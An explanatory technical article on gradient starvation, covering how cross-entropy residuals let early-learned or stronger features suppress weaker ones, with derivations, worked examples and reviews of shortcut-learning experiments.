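# Gradient starvation: how features learned early can suppress others in neural network training

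## How cross-entropy divides the learning signal among features

Gradient starvation is a proposed explanation for why trained neural networks often depend on one of several features that all predict the right answer and neglect the rest. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. During training, a formula called the loss scores the network's errors on labelled examples, and gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and an example can change the network only through the gradient it contributes. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, that contribution shrinks as the network grows confident in the example's correct label, no matter which feature the confidence rests on. A feature that the network learns quickly may therefore remove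 most of the gradient from which it could have learned the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect.

### Two cues, one of them used

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, give a clear example of this pattern. Each of their images showed one object with a shape, texture and colour. In some of the training sets, they matched colour to shape completely, so that every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange, for example, and either cue was enough to predict the label. They trained the image-recognition networks AlexNet and ResNet-50, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to the internal activations to measure how well it could recover each cue. From AlexNet, the classifier recovered colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in two layers it recovered shape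 less well than it had before the network was trained. When they matched shape to texture instead, the classifier recovered shape better than texture. In both cases, the cue it recovered better was the one that was easier to recover from an untrained network.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem with the same structure. A small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The moons are also smaller, so the network could classify the images by shape, location or number of white pixels alone. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when location no longer matched the label.

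Part of the explanation is that some cues are easier to use than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from its "availability", meaning how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks rely on available features more than their predictive power justifies. Related work describes a bias towards simple functions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, but only when the better fit outweighs the added complexity. Ease of use explains which cue a network learns first. It is less clear why the network does not learn the other, equally informative cue soon afterwards, which is what gradient starvation is meant to explain.

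### Features, shortcuts and cores

So far, "feature" has meant a property of the input that a person could name, such as colour or shape. The word has a different meaning in the main theorem on gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) proved in *Gradient Starvation*. The theorem's features come from a matrix computed before training, with one row per training example. Each row lists how the network's output on that example would respond to a small change in each weight, with the sign flipped for examples of the negative class. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent patterns, called singular directions. Each singular direction over the weights is a feature in the theorem's sense, called a "kernel feature" here to avoid confusion. The name comes from the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing very wide networks. A kernel feature does not necessarily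 match colour, shape or any other property a person could name.

Among nameable features, a core feature predicts the label both in training and in later use, while a shortcut feature predicts it only in training. Shortcut reliance means that a network's predictions depend on a shortcut feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from the hospitals it had trained on but poorly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's overall rate.

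Formal definitions of shortcut learning differ slightly. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires the spurious feature to carry information about the target during training that the core feature lacks. Reliance on such a feature is easy to explain because it improves the training predictions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study a case that is harder to explain, in which the core feature determines the label by itself. Hair colour in a photograph determines whether the person is blond, and the person's gender adds no information, yet networks trained on celebrity portraits still rely on gender. Since the network could drive its training loss to zero without this shortcut, the explanation has to come from how training proceeds.

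Starvation can also occur when the favoured feature is not a shortcut. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, colour and shape are both valid cues. Neglecting one does harm only if the favoured cue later stops working, and Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that when that cue keeps working, the neglect protects the network from overfitting.

### The residual

Take a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. For an input x the network produces a single raw number f(x), the logit, whose sign gives the predicted class. Multiplying the logit by the true label gives the margin:

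m = y · f(x)

The margin is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and it grows with confidence. (The distance from an input to the boundary where the predicted class flips is a different quantity, the input margin.) The probability that the network assigns to the correct class is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), and cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

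L(m) = −log p = log(1 + exp(−m))

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

dL/dm = −exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)) = −1 / (1 + exp(m)) = −(1 − p)

The quantity 1 − p is the residual, written r below: the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong class. By the chain rule, the gradient for any single weight w is

dL/dw = −r · y · ∂f/∂w

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the example changes w by an amount proportional to r · y · ∂f/∂w. The factor y · ∂f/∂w depends on the input and how the network processes it, and it sets the direction of the update, while the residual r scales it. The residual is a single number for the whole example and depends only on the margin, so two networks with the same margin have the same residual even if one relies on colour and the other on shape. All the features in an example therefore share the same residual, which scales the gradient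 each one contributes.

That supply runs down fast:

| Probability of the correct class | Margin | Residual | Pull, relative to an undecided network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 90% | 2.197 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 99% | 4.595 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 99.99% | 9.210 | 0.0001 | 0.02% |

The residual never reaches zero at a finite margin, so training under cross-entropy slows but never stops. An example that the network misclassifies has a residual above one half. If the easy feature fails on some training examples, they continue to produce large gradients, which favor other features that can classify them. Starvation should therefore be worst when the easy feature classifies every training example correctly.

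### A worked example

The smallest case that shows the effect is a linear classifier, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. Each input is its label (+1 or −1) times (3, 1), so either feature alone predicts the label perfectly, and the two features differ only in size.

For every example y · x = (3, 1), so each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of (3, 1) to the weights. The residual changes the length of the step and leaves its direction alone. After any amount of training the weights are therefore (3c, c) for some number c, and the margin is

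m = 3 · 3c + 1 · c = 9c + c = 10c

The strong cue is three times as large as the weak one but contributes nine times as much to the margin, because its weight grows three times as fast and each unit of that weight contributes three times as much.

Suppose training stops when the classifier is 99% confident. The margin is then 4.595, of which the strong cue supplies 4.14 and the weak cue 0.46. If the weak cue's input is set to zero, the classifier is still 98% confident. If the strong cue's input is set to zero instead, it is only about 61% confident, even though the weak cue was always correct in training. If the strong cue flips its sign while the weak one stays correct, the classifier gives the true class a probability of about 2.5%. Little gradient remains to correct this imbalance, since the residual is down to 0.01, or 1% of what a completely misclassified example would supply.

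One might object that the weak cue is simply small, and that a small cue learns slowly in any company. A comparison separates the two effects. If the steps are very short, the margin after training time t obeys

m + exp(m) − 1 = s · t

where s is the squared length of the input: 10 with both cues present, and 1 with the weak cue alone. With both cues, the classifier reaches 99% confidence at t ≈ 10.3. A classifier that trains for exactly as long on the weak cue alone reaches a margin of 2.2 and a confidence of 90%. So the weak cue's size does hold it back, but the company of the strong cue costs it the rest of the way down, from 90% to 61%.

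Training longer helps in principle. Alone, the weak cue takes a training time of about 103 to reach 99%. Alongside the strong cue, it reaches 99% only when the total margin is ten times 4.595, which takes roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ because the time grows exponentially with the margin. The weak cue's weight keeps rising throughout, but too slowly to matter in practice.

The inputs fix the ratio of the weights at 3:1, and the residual determines only how far the weights move along that line. The same direction also separates the two classes with the widest input margin, which is the starting point for one of the rival explanations. The example makes the weak cue easier to learn than it would be in a deep network, because the cue is supplied directly as an input. A deep network has to construct something like "shape" from pixels before it can put any weight on it.

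### What "suppressed" can mean

A feature that researchers call suppressed may be absent, slow or under-weighted. An absent feature leaves no usable trace in the network's internal activations. A slow feature is still growing when training ends but is far behind. An under-weighted feature is present in the activations, but the final layer makes little use of it. In the 3:1 example, the weak cue is both slow and under-weighted. It cannot be absent because the input supplies it.

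Many experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) trained a network on images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Randomly swapping the digits among the test images reduced the network's ability to rank the two classes to chance, while swapping the photographs left it perfect. This shows that the output ignores the photograph, but the network may either have never learned to distinguish cars from trucks or have learned to do so and given the result no weight in the last layer.

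Hermann and Lampinen fitted a new classifier to the activations, which comes closer to testing whether a feature is absent, and found a partial loss. The extent of the loss may also vary with depth. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) traces the encoding of spurious features mainly to a network's shallow layers and the forgetting of core features mainly to its deep ones.

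Three views of the matter compete, and they differ over which kind of suppression is at work and what brings it about.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced the idea of gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues formalised it. In this account, a feature that the network learns early shrinks the residuals, so the network learns other features slowly or not at all. To counter this, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which penalises large logits.

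Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the bias of cross-entropy training towards large margins, which a network can often reach with smaller weights by using a shortcut than by using the core feature. They propose training networks towards equal margins on all examples instead.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks often learn the core features well but that the final layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones. To correct this, they retrain only that layer on a small dataset in which the spurious features no longer predict the label.

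## The first statement: frequent features starve rare ones

In 2018 Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced the term "gradient starvation" for an effect of feature frequency. They claimed that when one feature occurs in every example of a class and another, equally reliable feature occurs in only some, the common feature keeps the network from learning the rare one properly. The claim takes up one section of a theoretical paper on how small networks learn to separate two classes. They presented the paper, which also compares cross-entropy with hinge loss, at a workshop on theoretical physics for deep learning.

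A year earlier, *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (2017) had presented a related idea. It measures how easy a new feature is to learn by how much the feature reduces the uncertainty about the label that remains given the network's existing features. The label carries a fixed amount of information, which the features have to share, and the paper calls this "feature competition". With two equally common classes the amount is one bit, so if a network is to learn ten features, at least one of them can add no more than a tenth of a bit. A second feature that only repeats the first's information about the label scores zero. The measure does not show how fast gradient descent would learn such a feature, which the 2018 model works out.

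### The model

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron takes the dot product of the input and its own weight vector w, then outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise (the ReLU rule). The logit is the sum of these outputs, each multiplied by the neuron's output weight z.

Each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂. Every example of the class contains x₁, but only a fraction λ contains x₂, and in the others that part of the input is zero. Neither feature occurs in the other class. If the class were "bicycle", x₁ might be the wheels and x₂ a bell that is visible in one photograph out of ten (λ = 0.1). A bell would identify a bicycle with certainty, just as wheels would.

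The proof needs strong assumptions. Inputs from the same class must point in broadly similar directions (positive inner products) and inputs from different classes must not (zero or negative inner products), so a straight boundary can separate the classes. Before training, each hidden neuron must already respond to only one class, and its output weight must have the sign that favours that class. Under these assumptions, training on an example changes only the neurons that respond to its class, so the proof can be reduced to analysing a single neuron with a positive output weight z.

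We write α for that neuron's response to x₁ and β for its response to x₂, and we assume both features have length one. An example with only x₁ then has a logit of zα, and an example with both features has a logit of z(α + β). An input with only x₂, which never occurs in training, would have a logit of zβ.

### Why the rare feature falls behind

For this class the logit is also the margin, so the residuals of the two kinds of training example are

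r₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(zα)) for x₁ only

r₁₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(z(α + β))) for both features

If gradient descent takes very short steps, the two responses grow at the rates

α′ = λ · z · r₁₂ + (1 − λ) · z · r₁

β′ = λ · z · r₁₂

All the examples contribute to α, while only those containing x₂ contribute to β. The response α also appears in the exponential in r₁₂, so every increase in α slows the growth of β. Once x₁ alone is enough for 99% confidence, r₁₂ is at most 0.01, and the examples that contain x₂ add almost nothing more to β.

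To turn this into a bound, note that β only ever grows, because z and the residuals are all positive. An example with both features therefore has a larger margin than an example with x₁ only, and a smaller residual: r₁₂ ≤ r₁. Replacing r₁ by r₁₂ in the equation for α can only make the right-hand side smaller, which gives

α′ ≥ λ · z · r₁₂ + (1 − λ) · z · r₁₂ = z · r₁₂ = β′ / λ

So α grows at least 1/λ times as fast as β. If α also starts at least 1/λ times as large as β, then α ≥ β/λ throughout training.

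Now suppose that training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. The examples with x₁ only are the last to get there, and at that moment zα = log((1 − δ)/δ). Since β is at most λα, the confidence for an input that contains only x₂ obeys

P(x₂ alone) ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−λ · log((1 − δ)/δ)))

The bound is easier to read in odds. If x₁ alone gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the class, x₂ alone gives at most 99 to the power λ. For λ = 0.1 that is about 1.6 to 1, or 61%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues list these upper limits on the confidence for x₂ alone:

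| Confidence at which training stops | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

A feature present in half of the examples is hardly affected. For a feature present in a tenth of them, continuing training from 99% to 99.99% cuts the remaining error a hundredfold but raises the limit by only eleven points.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that the network is unable to classify x₂, but the theorem shows only that its confidence is low. Because β is positive, the probability for x₂ alone stays above one half, so the network still classifies such an input correctly. Low confidence would cause an error only if another part of the input favored the wrong class.

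The stopping time matters too, because this model does learn the rare feature, only slowly. If training continued, β would keep growing, and the limit would rise towards 100% as δ shrinks. With λ = 0.1, the error probability on x₁ would have to fall to about one in 10²⁰ before the limit for x₂ reached 99%.

The proof also assumes a head start for x₁. For λ = 0.1, the untrained neuron must respond at least ten times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂, and the paper's appendix calls the resulting comparison "partly unfair". The appendix proves a version without this requirement, in which the exponent gains a term that depends on the starting values. If both responses start at 0.1, and z and α are equal when training stops, the limits for λ = 0.1 rise from 61% and 72% to roughly 66% and 77%, so the head start makes the result slightly stronger but isn't what produces it.

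### Rarity and competition

In this model, the network learns x₂ slowly both because x₂ appears less often and because, when it does appear, x₁ has already shrunk the residual. Only the second effect is starvation in the sense of the previous section, since the network would learn a rare feature slowly even if no other feature existed.

A simplified calculation separates the effect of rarity from the effect of appearing alongside x₁. In it, z is fixed at 1, α and β start at zero, λ is 0.1, and training stops when an example with only x₁ reaches a probability of 99%. At that point, an example with only x₂ reaches about 60%. If x₂ occurs just as often but only in examples without x₁, it reaches about 90% after the same training time. Rarity therefore explains the gap between 99% and 90%, and the presence of x₁ in the same examples explains the larger gap between 90% and 60%.

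A rare feature with its own examples can catch up because its residual is still high after the common feature's residual has shrunk. When the two features share their examples, they also share the residual, which shrinks as the network learns the common feature, so the rare feature can no longer catch up.

Later work sometimes mixes rarity with competition, but *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) deals mostly with rarity alone. It finds that features that are common in the data also appear in more of the trained networks, and it models learning as a draw in which a feature's chance of selection is proportional to its frequency. The draw does not depend on how confident the network already is.

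*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses the name "gradient starvation" for a problem in training language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The paper argues that common, easy tokens use up the training before the model has learned the rare tokens that determine the meaning. But each token is a separate prediction with its own residual, so confidence about a common token does not directly shrink the gradient from a rare one. The paper cites the 2021 work on starvation for the term, but the problem it describes is one of rarity.

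The 2018 theorem also does not explain why a network would favour one of two equally frequent features. If λ = 1, every example contains both features, α and β grow at the same rate, and the bound allows the same confidence for x₂ as for x₁. But in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the networks favoured either colour or shape even though every image contained both. Some other difference between the features must cause that preference.

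Tachet des Combes and colleagues have a result about size, but it compares two classes rather than two features of the same class. If each class consists of a single repeated input, the time needed to reach a given high confidence is roughly inversely proportional to the product of the input's length and the class's frequency. Doubling either one cuts the time by about half. Size can therefore substitute for frequency, as it did in the 3:1 example, and the formal definition of 2021 compares features by strength.

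### Bright dogs and dark cats

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the idea on a realistic network, using a public collection of 12,500 cat and 12,500 dog photographs. They rescaled the pixel values, which normally run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), to between 0 and 127 for cats and between 128 and 255 for dogs, which added a feature that separated the classes perfectly. They then trained a deep image-recognition network similar to VGG16, a standard design, without any regularisation (measures against overfitting) to isolate the effect of the added feature.

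The network correctly classified 100% of the training images and 100% of the test images that had the same change in brightness, but 43.2% of the unaltered test images.

The network almost certainly relied on brightness. Its score was below the roughly 50% that guessing would give on an evenly divided test set. This may be because brightness in ordinary photographs is slightly correlated with the wrong label, for instance if the dogs in them are a little darker than the cats.

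Tachet des Combes and colleagues also infer that features such as whiskers and body shape "were not learnt", because these are far less frequent than the difference in brightness. The accuracy figures cannot establish this. As in the digit-and-photograph experiment of Shah and colleagues, the network may have learned the animal features, but they were outweighed by the brightness cue that every untouched photograph also contains. Testing on photographs that all had the same medium brightness would have removed that cue. Fitting a new classifier to the activations, as Hermann and Lampinen later did, would have been a more direct test.

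The rescaling squeezed each training image into half the normal range, so an untouched photograph has about twice the contrast of the training images. Some of the failure may come from this mismatch.

The experiment is also a weak test of the theorem. Brightness was more frequent than whiskers, which not every photograph of a cat shows clearly, but it was also a far larger signal, spread over every pixel, and far easier to extract. Any of these advantages could explain why the network relied on it. Brightening only some of the dogs, and varying the proportion, would have isolated the effect of frequency, the one quantity the theorem is about.

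### Starvation as a form of Occam's razor

Starvation may also help networks do well on new data. Large networks have enough weights to memorise a training set with random labels, yet they usually do well on new data when the labels are real. Something in training must steer them away from memorising, an effect researchers call implicit regularisation. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that starvation is part of it. The network learns what many examples have in common, its residuals shrink, and little gradient remains for the peculiarities of single images. They compare this to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, because the network reaches the simplest explanation first.

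If a scratch appears in only one of the 12,500 photographs of a class, λ = 0.00008. Under the paper's bound, when the network reaches 99% confidence on the feature that all the photographs share, the scratch alone can bring it to at most about 50.01% confidence.

The comparison with Occam's razor is loose, because the theorem ranks features by frequency, and frequency and simplicity don't always go together. The protection also covers only the examples that the common feature classifies correctly. A photograph with the wrong label keeps a large residual, which pushes the network towards memorising whatever is peculiar to that photograph. The theorem also doesn't distinguish a scratch from an equally rare bicycle bell, although the scratch is an accident and the bell is reliable evidence. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that a network which has ignored informative but rare features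 will do badly on data in which those features occur on their own.

*Gradient Starvation* (2021) discusses both the benefit and the harm under the heading "friend or foe". Whether starvation helps or hurts depends on whether the dominant feature still works in the test data. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book perfectly by learning to follow the arrows. In their view, learning the arrows is fine in itself, but nothing then pushes the network to learn chess, even though the book contains everything it would need.

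If starvation does protect against overfitting, as they conjecture, weakening it should somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. The experiments in *Gradient Starvation* test this only indirectly, by comparing ordinary training with the logit penalty of spectral decoupling. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test accuracy was 92.8% without the penalty and 92.9% with it. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. Larger penalties reduced accuracy on ordinary test images. On the celebrity portraits, where most of the test images preserve the link between gender and hair colour, average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. However, Pezeshki and colleagues had tuned that penalty for the group on which the network did worst, so the drop may come from losing a shortcut that still worked for most portraits rather than from overfitting.

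## The derivation in the neural tangent kernel regime

The 2018 model ranks features by how often they occur, so it ranks two cues equally if both appear in every image. Pezeshki and colleagues instead rank features by strength, which is how much the network's outputs change when the weights move in a feature's direction. They simplify the network by working in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, the limit of very wide networks, where the output depends linearly on the weights. For such a network with two features, they prove that strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's use of the weaker one.

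### A network that is linear in its weights

A deep network multiplies its weights together, layer after layer, so its output is a complicated function of them. Close to the starting weights θ₀, however, the function is nearly a straight line. If θ stands for the list of all the weights, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∂f/∂θ

where ∂f/∂θ is the list of derivatives at the start of training. In an ordinary network, training moves the weights so far that these derivatives change and the approximation fails. In a very wide network, so many weights share the work that each one hardly has to move. In the limit of infinite width, the derivatives keep their initial values throughout training. The network is then a linear classifier, like the one in the 3:1 example, except that its inputs are the derivatives instead of the raw features. Its output can still be a curved function of the image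 x.

The kernel is a table with one entry for each pair of examples, equal to the dot product of their lists of derivatives. A large entry means that a training step on one example also changes the output on the other. In the NTK regime, this table stays the same throughout training, which makes the mathematics manageable.

The approximation's accuracy for a real network depends mostly on whether the kernel stays fixed. Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to predict a number for each point on a circle. With the kernel frozen at its initial value, a network of finite width stayed close to the infinite-width theory, and the error shrank with the square root of the width. The theory broke down only when the kernel could change during training. Narrow networks then reached a lower loss by strengthening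 the kernel components that were already strongest. These results are for regression, so they don't carry over directly to cross-entropy. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all their experimental networks outside the NTK regime, and they use those experiments to test whether their conclusions hold there.

### Kernel features, strengths and responses

The kernel features come from the label-signed gradient matrix of the first section. Its entry for example i and weight k, yᵢ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₖ, is the growth in the margin of example i per unit of change in that weight. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a product of three simpler ones, U S Vᵀ, and each of the three has a role in the theory:

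| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| vⱼ, a column of V | kernel feature j | a direction in which all the weights can shift together |
| sⱼ, an entry of S | strength of feature j | how much a shift of length one along vⱼ changes the margins overall |
| uᵢⱼ, an entry of U | loading of feature j on example i | how that change is spread over the examples, and with which sign |

A unit shift along vⱼ changes the margin of example i by sⱼ · uᵢⱼ. The feature pushes the example towards its correct class if the loading is positive and towards the wrong class if it is negative. The columns of U are orthogonal to each other, as are those of V, so no kernel feature partially duplicates another.

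The network's response to feature j measures how much of its output lies along that feature. If mᵢ is the margin of example i, measured from its value before training, then

zⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢⱼ · mᵢ and, in reverse, mᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ · zⱼ

The second equation gives each example's margin as the sum of the feature responses, each multiplied by that feature's loading on the example.

Changing an example's label flips the sign of its row in the matrix, which flips the signs of that example's loadings but leaves every vⱼ and sⱼ unchanged. The inputs and the untrained network therefore determine the kernel features and their strengths, while the labels determine only whether a feature helps or hurts on each example.

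### The definition of starvation

Pezeshki and colleagues minimise cross-entropy plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

L(θ) = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, whereas in the 2018 model it stood for a feature's frequency. The weights in this formula are measured from their starting values, so the penalty pulls them back towards those values, while ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero.

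Let zⱼ* be the response to feature j at the minimum of this loss. In the definition of *Gradient Starvation*, feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

In words, if feature i became slightly stronger and everything else stayed the same, the trained network would respond less to feature j. The definition compares two trained networks, each at the minimum of its own loss, and doesn't involve the order in which they learn the features.

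The sign of the response zⱼ is a matter of convention, because reversing the signs of both vⱼ and the loadings uᵢⱼ leaves the matrix unchanged but turns zⱼ into −zⱼ. A falling response means the network uses the feature less only if the signs are chosen so that the response is positive, as it is in the cases below.

### From weights to residuals

A modern network has millions of weights, and with cross-entropy the equations for training them are coupled and have no exact solution. The derivation therefore replaces the weights with one unknown per example, using a Legendre transformation, which describes a curve by its tangent lines instead of its points.

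The loss curve log(1 + exp(−m)) bends upwards everywhere, so each of its tangent lines lies below it and touches it at one point. If a tangent has slope −α, it crosses the vertical axis at the height

H(α) = −α · log α − (1 − α) · log(1 − α)

which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. The loss at any margin is the height of the highest tangent line there:

log(1 + exp(−m)) = max over α of [H(α) − α · m]

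The best α is minus the slope of the loss at that margin, and the first section of this reference derived that slope as −(1 − p). So α, which Pezeshki and colleagues introduce as a variational parameter, is the residual r. (The formula for it in the main text of the paper lacks the minus sign, which the appendix supplies.)

With the loss in this form, the weights appear only in the margins, where they are linear, and in the penalty, where they are squared. For any fixed residuals, the best weights follow by simple algebra:

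θ = (1/λ) · Σᵢ rᵢ · yᵢ · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ

Each example pulls on the weights in proportion to its residual, and weight decay holds the sum in check. Substituting this back leaves a problem in the residuals alone, called the dual problem:

maximise Σᵢ H(rᵢ) − (1/2λ) · Σᵢₖ rᵢ · Kᵢₖ · rₖ, where K = U S² Uᵀ

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel with the labels' signs attached. To reach the maximum, Pezeshki and colleagues let the residuals climb the slope of this expression at a rate η, which gives their central equation:

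drᵢ/dt = η · [log((1 − rᵢ)/rᵢ) − (1/λ) · Σₖ Kᵢₖ · rₖ]

The logarithm grows without limit as a residual approaches 0 or 1, which keeps every residual between those values. In the other term, the diagonal entries of K push each residual down, and the off-diagonal entries let one example's residual affect another's. The process always converges to the single point where the two terms balance, because the expression it maximizes has only one peak.

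At that balance,

log((1 − rᵢ)/rᵢ) = (1/λ) · Σₖ Kᵢₖ · rₖ

One can also derive this equation without the transformation, by equating the margin written in terms of the residual (the left-hand side) with the margin that the optimal weights produce (the right-hand side). The transformation adds a process in t, but the theorem on starvation uses only the end point of that process.

The responses at the end point are

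zⱼ* = (sⱼ²/λ) · Σᵢ uᵢⱼ · rᵢ

This derivation formalizes the first section's argument about shared residuals. Each kernel feature's share depends on its squared strength and its loadings. If a strong feature lowers the residuals of the examples that a weak feature depends on, the weak feature's response falls.

### Two cases without starvation

The balance equation generally has no closed-form solution because each residual depends on all the others. Pezeshki and colleagues first simplify it by replacing log(1 − r) with −r, which is accurate when the residuals are small. They then find two special cases in which the examples no longer affect each other.

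In the first case, all the kernel features have the same strength s. The matrix K is then s² on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so each example has an equation to itself, and every residual takes the same value:

r = W(q)/q, with q = 1 + s²/λ

W is the Lambert function, defined by W(q) · exp(W(q)) = q. The response to feature j is (s²/λ) · r times the sum of the feature's loadings, so features of equal strength can have different responses. The response is large for a feature that pushes every example towards its correct class, because its loadings have a large sum, and small for one that helps on some examples and hurts on others.

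In the second case, each feature belongs to a single example, so strengthening a feature reduces that example's residual without changing any other. This resembles the case in the previous section where the rare feature has its own examples.

The approximation introduces little error in these cases. For s = 2 and λ = 1, it gives a residual of 0.265, and the exact equation gives 0.261.

### The coupling and the theorem

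To produce starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues start from the second case and let each feature leak slightly into the other's example. With two examples and two features, the loadings are

| | Feature 1 (strong) | Feature 2 (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | √(1 − δ²) | −δ |
| Example 2 | δ | √(1 − δ²) |

where δ is a small positive number. Feature 1 mainly serves example 1 but also helps a little on example 2. Feature 2 mainly serves example 2 and hurts a little on example 1. The minus sign is unavoidable, because the two columns have to be at right angles. The entry of K that connects the two examples is

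K₁₂ = δ · √(1 − δ²) · (s₁² − s₂²)

It vanishes if δ is zero or if the strengths are equal, which recovers the two solvable cases.

The theorem states that if s₁² > s₂², then dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0: the strong feature starves the weak one.

Making feature 1 stronger has two opposing effects on feature 2. It raises the margin of example 2, which lowers that example's residual and weakens the main signal for learning feature 2. It also lowers the residual of example 1, where feature 2 reduces the margin, and this weakens the signal against learning feature 2. The proof has to show that the first effect is larger.

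For this, Pezeshki and colleagues solve the simplified equation near δ = 0, keep only the terms proportional to δ, and differentiate. Their result is a long expression in Lambert functions. If a and b are the residuals that examples 1 and 2 would have without the coupling, it reduces to

dz₂*/d(s₁²) ≈ −δ · s₂² · (1 − a/b) / [(s₁² + λ + λ/a) · (s₂² + λ + λ/b)]

Everything in the denominator is positive. The example with the stronger feature has the smaller residual, so a < b and the bracket (1 − a/b) is positive too. With δ positive, the derivative is negative, which proves the theorem.

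The formula also applies outside the theorem's conditions, when feature 1 is the weaker of the two. In that case a is larger than b and the derivative changes sign, so strengthening feature 1 raises the response to feature 2. Starvation begins only once feature 1 is the stronger feature.

The small-residual approximation is the least worrying one in the proof. Using the exact logarithm replaces a and 1/a with slightly different expressions, but the sign stays the same as long as a and b are below one half. They always are, because without the coupling each example's own feature gives it a positive margin. The assumption that δ is small matters more, since the proof covers only the first-order effect.

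### The two-example case in numbers

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two training examples and a much larger coupling, δ = 0.6. The loadings of feature 1 are then 0.8 and 0.6, and those of feature 2 are −0.6 and 0.8. They fix s₂ at 2, increase s₁ from 2 to 6, and plot the paths of the two responses during training. As s₁ grows, z₁ ends higher and z₂ ends lower.

They do not state the value of λ or list the final responses, so the numbers that follow are a separate calculation, which solves the exact balance equation with λ = 1. For s₁ = 6, the entries of K are

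K₁₁ = 0.64 · 36 + 0.36 · 4 = 24.48

K₁₂ = 0.48 · (36 − 4) = 15.36

K₂₂ = 0.36 · 36 + 0.64 · 4 = 15.52

and the two residuals have to satisfy

log((1 − r₁)/r₁) = 24.48 · r₁ + 15.36 · r₂

log((1 − r₂)/r₂) = 15.36 · r₁ + 15.52 · r₂

The solution is r₁ ≈ 0.057 and r₂ ≈ 0.091. The responses follow from the residuals, here with one more digit:

z₁ = 36 · (0.8 · 0.0571 + 0.6 · 0.0914) ≈ 3.62

z₂ = 4 · (0.8 · 0.0914 − 0.6 · 0.0571) ≈ 0.155

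The same steps give the other rows of this table, which adds one strength below the range in the paper and one above it:

| Strength s₁ | Residual r₁ | Residual r₂ | Response z₁ | Response z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (feature 1 absent) | 0.530 | 0.460 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 1.46 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.164 | 0.186 | 2.19 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.141 | 2.76 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 0.112 | 3.23 | 0.172 |
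| 6 | 0.057 | 0.091 | 3.62 | 0.155 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 6.48 | 0.048 |

From s₁ = 2 to s₁ = 6, the response to the weak feature falls by about a quarter, although the feature itself has not changed. Its share of the margin of example 2, the example it mainly helps classify, drops from 16% to about 5%. Changing λ affects the size of the fall but not its direction. With λ = 0.1, z₂ falls from about 0.53 to 0.36. Under a logit penalty or squared loss, z₂ would not depend on s₁ at all.

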